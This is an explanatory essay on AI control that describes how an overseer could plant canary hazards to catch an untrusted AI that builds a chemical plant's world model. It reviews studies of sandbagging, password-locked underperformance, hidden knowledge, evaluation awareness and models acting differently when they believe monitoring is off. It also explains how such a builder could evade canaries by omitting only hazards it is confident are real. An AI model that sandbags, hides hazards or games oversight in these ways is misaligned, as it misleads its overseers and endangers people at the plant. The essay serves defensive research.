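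Random selection would deal with this problem more directly. The overseer could list possible combinations of chemicals and conditions in the plant, test a random sample in the laboratory, and use any hazards it finds as canaries. Within that list, the builder would have no reason to expect the overseer to know about one hazard rather than another. But if one combination in 50 is hazardous, finding 20 canaries would take about 1,000 laboratory tests. The overseer would also have to keep the results secret from the builder, and the canaries would not represent hazards outside the list, such as a faulty pump.

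### Measuring recognisability before the test

An overseer can check whether planted hazards stand out by showing a model pairs of hazards from the plant's records, one planted and one real, and asking which is planted. This applies the UK institute's method to individual hazards. The overseer needs a set of real hazards they already know about. The judging model should see the same documents as the model that builds the world model, because a mismatch may be visible only in the surrounding logs.

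Even then, the result would be imprecise. With 20 canaries, 40 known real hazards and a measured AUROC of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.66. If the true AUROC were 0.66, the chance that the builder omits at least one of the 20 canaries would be 47%, compared with 88% at 0.5. Asking more judges about the same hazards would reduce some noise, but only testing more hazards would show whether the overseer's methods generally produce convincing canaries.

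Choosing the judge is difficult too. A copy of the untrusted builder has the right abilities but might deliberately underperform, while a trusted model may answer honestly but be worse at noticing clues. Li and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes find signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity without asking it. That requires access to the model's internals, which its developer may not provide.

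The overseer can get a clearer answer when the judge succeeds. If a trusted model, or even a simple statistical program, can reliably pick out the canaries, a more capable builder probably can too. The overseer should replace those canaries and test the new set with different questions, because keeping only the canaries that one judge missed could select for that judge's blind spots. Souly and colleagues raise a similar concern about Petri, which can rewind a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious. Petri might settle on a version of the conversation in which the model is still suspicious but Petri can't detect it.

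### Deterrence through uncertainty

A builder that can't be sure which hazards are canaries might decide not to omit any. The overseer could encourage this by telling the builder that some hazards are planted, but not which ones, as Houston's laboratory does with its blind tests.

Whether canaries deter omissions depends on the builder's possible gains and losses. If the builder loses L when the overseer catches an omission and gains G when an omission goes undetected, it should include a hazard whenever the odds that the hazard is real are below L/G. With 20 exchangeable canaries and 40 real hazards, the odds are two to one for every hazard, so a loss slightly more than twice the gain deters the builder. If the builder can tell real hazards from canaries with an AUROC of 0.76, the odds are about 12 to one for the least real-looking hazard it would omit in the model above. At 0.89, they are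 about 83 to one. The loss must be at least that many times the gain to deter these omissions, and larger still for the hazards that look most real.

The builder must also care about the loss, which could be tighter monitoring or no longer being used on other projects. The overseer would have to carry out the threat reliably, which is harder when honest builders miss canaries too. It isn't clear that current models weigh risks this way. A line about testing greatly changed Fable 5.2's behaviour in peralice's honeypot but barely changed Fable 5.1's. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from telling models they were in an evaluation.

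Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in their tests, but warn that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of not being caught. The risk of being caught would make such an AI include any hazard it thought might be planted, but it would still omit any it was confident was real.

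## What a missed canary shows about intent

A builder that omits only hazards it is sure were not planted will never drop a canary on purpose. A less careful builder might, but an honest one can also miss a canary by accident. So if the cleaning agent's reaction is missing from the finished model, the overseer knows that the model is incomplete but not why.

### Three explanations for the same gap

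The builder may have been unable to infer the reaction, misunderstood what the model had to cover, or known about the reaction and left it out. Misunderstandings are easy to overlook. In Aguilar Martín's chess variant, Claude Sonnet noticed the games its program got wrong but trusted the incomplete instructions. A builder whose instructions mention only "normal operation" might leave out a reaction that starts when the cooling fails.

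The overseer can't observe the cause directly, but the three explanations predict different results if the overseer changes something and tries again.

| What the overseer does | Inability | Unclear task | Deliberate omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same material to equally capable trusted builders | They often miss the reaction too | They often miss it too | They usually include it |
| States exactly which kinds of process the model must cover | Little change | The builder includes the reaction | The builder may include it, because omitting it is now riskier |
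| Compares equally hard rules that do and don't affect safety | Similar miss rates | Similar, unless the instructions seemed to exclude one kind | More misses among rules that block what the builder wants |
| Convinces the builder that nobody will check | No change | No change | More omissions |

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that takes the bait in a honeypot has provided evidence of misalignment, while a model that refrains has provided no evidence against it. Passing a canary test is equally weak evidence of good intentions. But failing one is much weaker evidence of bad intentions than taking the bait, because a well-meaning builder can easily overlook a reaction.

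### Models that underperform selectively

Deliberate omission is a plausible explanation for a missed canary only if language models can underperform selectively. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) showed that even older models could. When instructed to, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They had only mediocre success training a model to give the same answers as a weaker one.

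Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest experiment to selective omission in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They trained a model that reported about 93% of easy software flaws and none of the hard ones, although it often identified the hard ones in its reasoning. The hard flaws were of types that a weaker model usually missed. An overseer who used that weaker model as the trusted builder would see both models miss the same flaws and probably conclude, wrongly, that the flaws were too hard to find.

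In both studies the researchers caused the underperformance, so the results show what models can do, not what they are inclined to do. Haroen and colleagues tested 13 open-weight reasoning models and found none that reliably hid misaligned behaviour without instructions or special training.

### An auditing game with five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether investigators could tell sandbagging from ordinary weakness. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones.

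Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Both came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and imitated a much smaller Llama model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak did it only on hacking challenges. The other three models were benign but had features meant to mislead the blue team. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

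In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They gave each benign model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging, gave Cedar 25%, and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. The rules rewarded confident answers, so these percentages are probably exaggerated, but the ranking was still very poor.

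Reading transcripts did not help much, because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a real weaker model. It also led to false suspicions of innocent models. An AI agent that analysed Baobab's answers flagged the model's 49.9% score as suspiciously close to 50%. The blue team also suspected Yew, even though they had an identical small model as a trusted reference, because they expected a larger model to do better. Overseers could easily make the same mistake with a new builder that has a reputation for brilliance.

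Trying different prompts was no more reliable. The blue team hoped that the right instructions would sharply raise a sandbagger's score, but benign models often improved just as much, sometimes after irrelevant additions such as Bible verses. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so the trusted reference was a poor guide to what was normal.

The most useful method in this phase was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes trained to detect deception gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. Double negatives also triggered them, which caused false alarms for Baobab. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

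In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a task, then measured how much it improved on the rest. This exposed Cedar and reduced their suspicion of Maple. But they cleared Oak, which they had correctly suspected before, because its hacking had not improved after training on other tasks. They ended with two of five correct. According to a later analysis, training Oak on a hacking challenge would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points, but the team hadn't had time to do this.

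Training on a single demonstration from a task brought both sandbaggers to their full performance on that task, but it also improved some benign models. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference gained ten on a set of reasoning problems. A large improvement after training is therefore some evidence of sandbagging, but an honest model may also improve because it needed an example.

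For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task itself to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. Removal succeeds as long as no model still underperforms after training. Detection must also avoid accusing honest models, which the blue team did worst at.

The recommendation is sensible, but it rests on a small experiment with one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round. The tasks had clear right answers, unlike the task of building a world model of a whole plant. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. In the practice round, where the sandbaggers were cruder and the benign models had no misleading habits, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and made no false accusations.

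### Checking whether the builder knows the answer

Inability would be a much less likely explanation if the overseer could show that the builder knew about the missing reaction. Psychologists use multiple-choice questions to test for faked memory loss. A person who doesn't know the answers should score near chance, so someone who scores far below chance probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

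*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small language models for below-chance scores, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. The models were instructed to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, tended to choose E or F whatever the question, so its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions where E was correct.

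The vague instruction was part of the reason. When Cacioli told the models to choose the answer they thought least likely to be correct, two of the three scored well below chance, one as low as 2.4%. Those two could avoid right answers but hadn't interpreted "underperform" as an instruction to do so.

An overseer could ask a builder 20 questions about missing hazards, each with four possible answers. A builder that guessed at random would get all 20 wrong only about 0.3% of the time, so a score of zero would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge. A careful builder could avoid giving this evidence by getting five right, the average score from guessing.

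*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) instead uses a model's internal activity to work out which answer the model recognises from a set containing the right answer and plausible wrong ones. When eight models were instructed to answer falsely, the method identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions whose answers the models hadn't learned. After training that removed the knowledge, recognition fell to about that lower level.

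For the reactor, the overseer could ask at what temperature the cleaning agent starts to react. If the builder recognised the right answer, inability would be a less likely explanation for the omission. It would still be possible, because a builder may recognise an answer that it would never have worked out from 12 odd batches. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained to hide its recognition can defeat it.

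Haroen and colleagues tested the prediction in the last row of the table above, that a dishonest model will omit more when it expects no check. They told Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to care only about sales and to hide this goal from its developers. A customer then asked whether a subscription had any drawbacks. When a memo said monitoring was off, Kimi withheld the drawbacks in only 11% of conversations, often because it suspected a trap. The researchers then trained it on invented documents that made the memo believable, and the rate rose to 90%. The training changed the rate little when monitoring was on.

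This is promising because a builder's beliefs about monitoring shouldn't affect how hard a reaction is to find. But Kimi's dishonest goal came from its instructions, and Haroen and colleagues stress that finding no change would not show that a model is honest. The training can also damage a model's reasoning, which might itself cause omissions. An overseer who tried this on a copy of the builder would need to check that the copy modelled harmless rules as well as before.

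### A matched comparison

The overseer can also test whether the builder omits rules selectively, without retraining it or seeing inside it. Suppose the overseer plants 40 rules in the reactor's records. Twenty are safety-critical, meaning that leaving out any one of them could let the verifier approve a dangerous controller. The other 20 are harmless to leave out, such as a rule about how a new filter changes the flow of cooling water. Trusted builders miss rules from the two groups equally often, but the untrusted builder misses eight safety-critical rules and two harmless ones.

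Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the builder is equally likely to miss any rule. There are about 848 million ways to choose ten missing rules from the 40. In about 27.5 million of them, eight or more of the missing rules are safety-critical, so the one-sided p-value is 27.5/848, or about 0.03. An overseer who would have been equally suspicious of the opposite pattern should double it to about 0.06. Like the rejection thresholds, the calculation assumes that misses are independent.

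Even a reliable difference would show only that the builder treated the two groups differently. The developer may have trained the builder to avoid detailed descriptions of explosions, so it leaves out the reactions that cause them. Taylor and colleagues note that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge can accidentally produce a model that still has the knowledge but underperforms. In neither case would the builder be trying to get a dangerous plan approved.

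Imperfect matching could also produce the result. Suppose the safety-critical rules are somewhat harder for this builder, and it unintentionally misses 33% of them and 20% of the harmless ones. The odds of a miss are then twice as high for a safety-critical rule. Given ten misses, the chance that at least eight are safety-critical rises from 3% to 19%. If the odds were three times as high, the chance would be 37%.

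A trial with ten trusted builders can't fully rule this out. If they missed 40 of 200 chances in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.6 to 1.6. That interval applies only to the trusted builders, and the untrusted builder may have different strengths. The auditing game showed how misleading a trusted reference can be.

A better design uses the same rule in both roles. In one version of the documents, the reactor's relief system can't handle the pressure from the cleaning agent's reaction, and in the other it easily can. The logs and the evidence for the reaction are identical. For each rule, the overseer tosses a coin to decide which version the builder receives. Safety-critical rules would then be no harder on average, so a clear difference in omission rates would show that the builder responded to the rule's consequences, but not why it did.

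The overseer should also consider how common dishonest builders are. Suppose one builder in 100 deliberately omits safety-critical rules, and such builders produce a split this uneven half the time. If 3% of honest builders do so by chance, only about 13% of the builders with this result are dishonest. If the imperfect matching raises the rate among honest builders to 19%, under 3% of the builders with this result are dishonest. These proportions are invented, but they show why the result justifies closer investigation but doesn't justify an accusation.

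### Training the builder with canaries

An overseer who can't tell why a builder misses hazards can still try to train it to include them. A 2026 study by researchers at the MATS training programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic tested whether such training works when the supervisor is weaker than the model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that one team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time. Another team tried to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming, using ten verified answers and two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

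Supervised fine-tuning, one of the two kinds of training they used, teaches a model to reproduce example answers. It recovered 85% to 94% of the lost performance with answers from GPT-4o-mini, but only 40% on mathematics with answers from Llama. Training on the ten verified answers alone recovered 83% to 99%.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that the supervisor judges to be good. Used alone, it almost always failed because the model learned to write convincing wrong answers. Rewarding the model only on the ten verified problems also failed, because it almost never gave a correct answer to reward. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with Llama as the supervisor. The fine-tuning apparently disrupted the model's habit of answering wrongly, so that it gave some correct answers, which the rewards then reinforced.

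The results were much worse when the model could tell training from real use. With Llama as the supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the earlier progress because the model learned to answer correctly in training but still sandbagged in use. A builder that recognises training or canaries could likewise include hazards only when it is being trained or tested. The tasks were also short, and the researchers had created the sandbagging themselves, so a builder with its own reasons to omit hazards might be harder to correct.

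Canaries could provide the verified answers. The overseer knows how the cleaning agent behaves, so they can write a correct model of its reaction and use it as a training example. If ten such answers can restore most of a model's performance on mathematics, a small set of canaries might improve a builder considerably. However, *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* warns that future models may reason in ways that are difficult to imitate, which may make good examples harder to write.

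Training on canaries can also ruin them as a test. A builder that sees ten examples of invented reactions may learn to include every hazard it knows about, as the overseer intends, or it may learn to recognise invented reactions and include only those. Either way, it would do better on similar canaries. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. It cites an earlier finding that training against a model's bad behaviour can teach the model to hide what triggers that behaviour.

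The overseer must therefore keep separate canaries for testing, but a random split isn't enough. If the same person invented all 20 reactions with the same simulator, the ten in the test set will share patterns that the builder learned from the other ten. It would be safer to train on invented reactions and test on hazards from laboratory work or unpublished accidents. The logs, file formats and instructions should look the same in training and testing.

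Keeping the sets separate leaves fewer canaries for testing. If the overseer uses 10 of the 20 canaries for training, a perfect score on the other 10 puts an upper bound of 25.9% on the omission rate, compared with 13.9% for a perfect score on all 20.

The overseer can check what the builder learned from training by comparing the builder's progress on new canaries and on real hazards that engineers discovered late at other plants. Suppose the builder captures 12 of 20 in each group before training, and 19 canaries but 13 real hazards afterwards. If the two groups were still equally easy to capture, a gap at least this large in favour of the canaries would occur about 2% of the time. The training has therefore probably taught the builder more about canaries than about real hazards.

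Oak's case suggests another limit. Because Oak sandbagged only on hacking, training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking. A builder that hides one pump fault might learn to model every chemical reaction in the training set and still hide the fault. Training on the task itself works best when the overseer has a correct example of what the builder is withholding, which nobody has in the most dangerous cases.

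### Acting without settling intent

A plant's operators can decide that a model is unsafe to use without knowing its builder's motive. If eight of 20 safety-critical canaries are missing, the overseer should reject the model whether the builder was dishonest, confused or not capable enough. The rejection threshold should be based on the miss rate the plant can tolerate, and setting it in advance avoids an argument about the builder's character.

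Adding the overseer's correct rules for the missed canaries to the model fills only the gaps the overseer already knew about. If the builder misses real hazards at the same rate, about 40% of them are also missing (95% confidence interval roughly 19% to 64%). A useful repair has to look for those too, perhaps by giving the builder clearer instructions and more time, then testing the new model with fresh canaries. Such a repair may be enough if the original task was unclear.

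Otherwise, the overseer can use another builder, preferably from a different developer, and investigate every hazard that appears in only one model. If each builder misses 40% of hazards independently, both will miss 16%. Shared blind spots would raise that figure, and two dishonest builders might leave out the same hazard for the same reason. Even so, a second model gives the overseer specific disagreements to examine, which is easier than searching a single model for omissions.

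Intent matters more when the overseer decides what else to check. An unreadable folder may affect only one reactor model, but deliberate omission would cast doubt on everything the builder has written. If the overseer plans to retrain the builder, they should save a copy first, because retraining could remove the behaviour investigators need to study.
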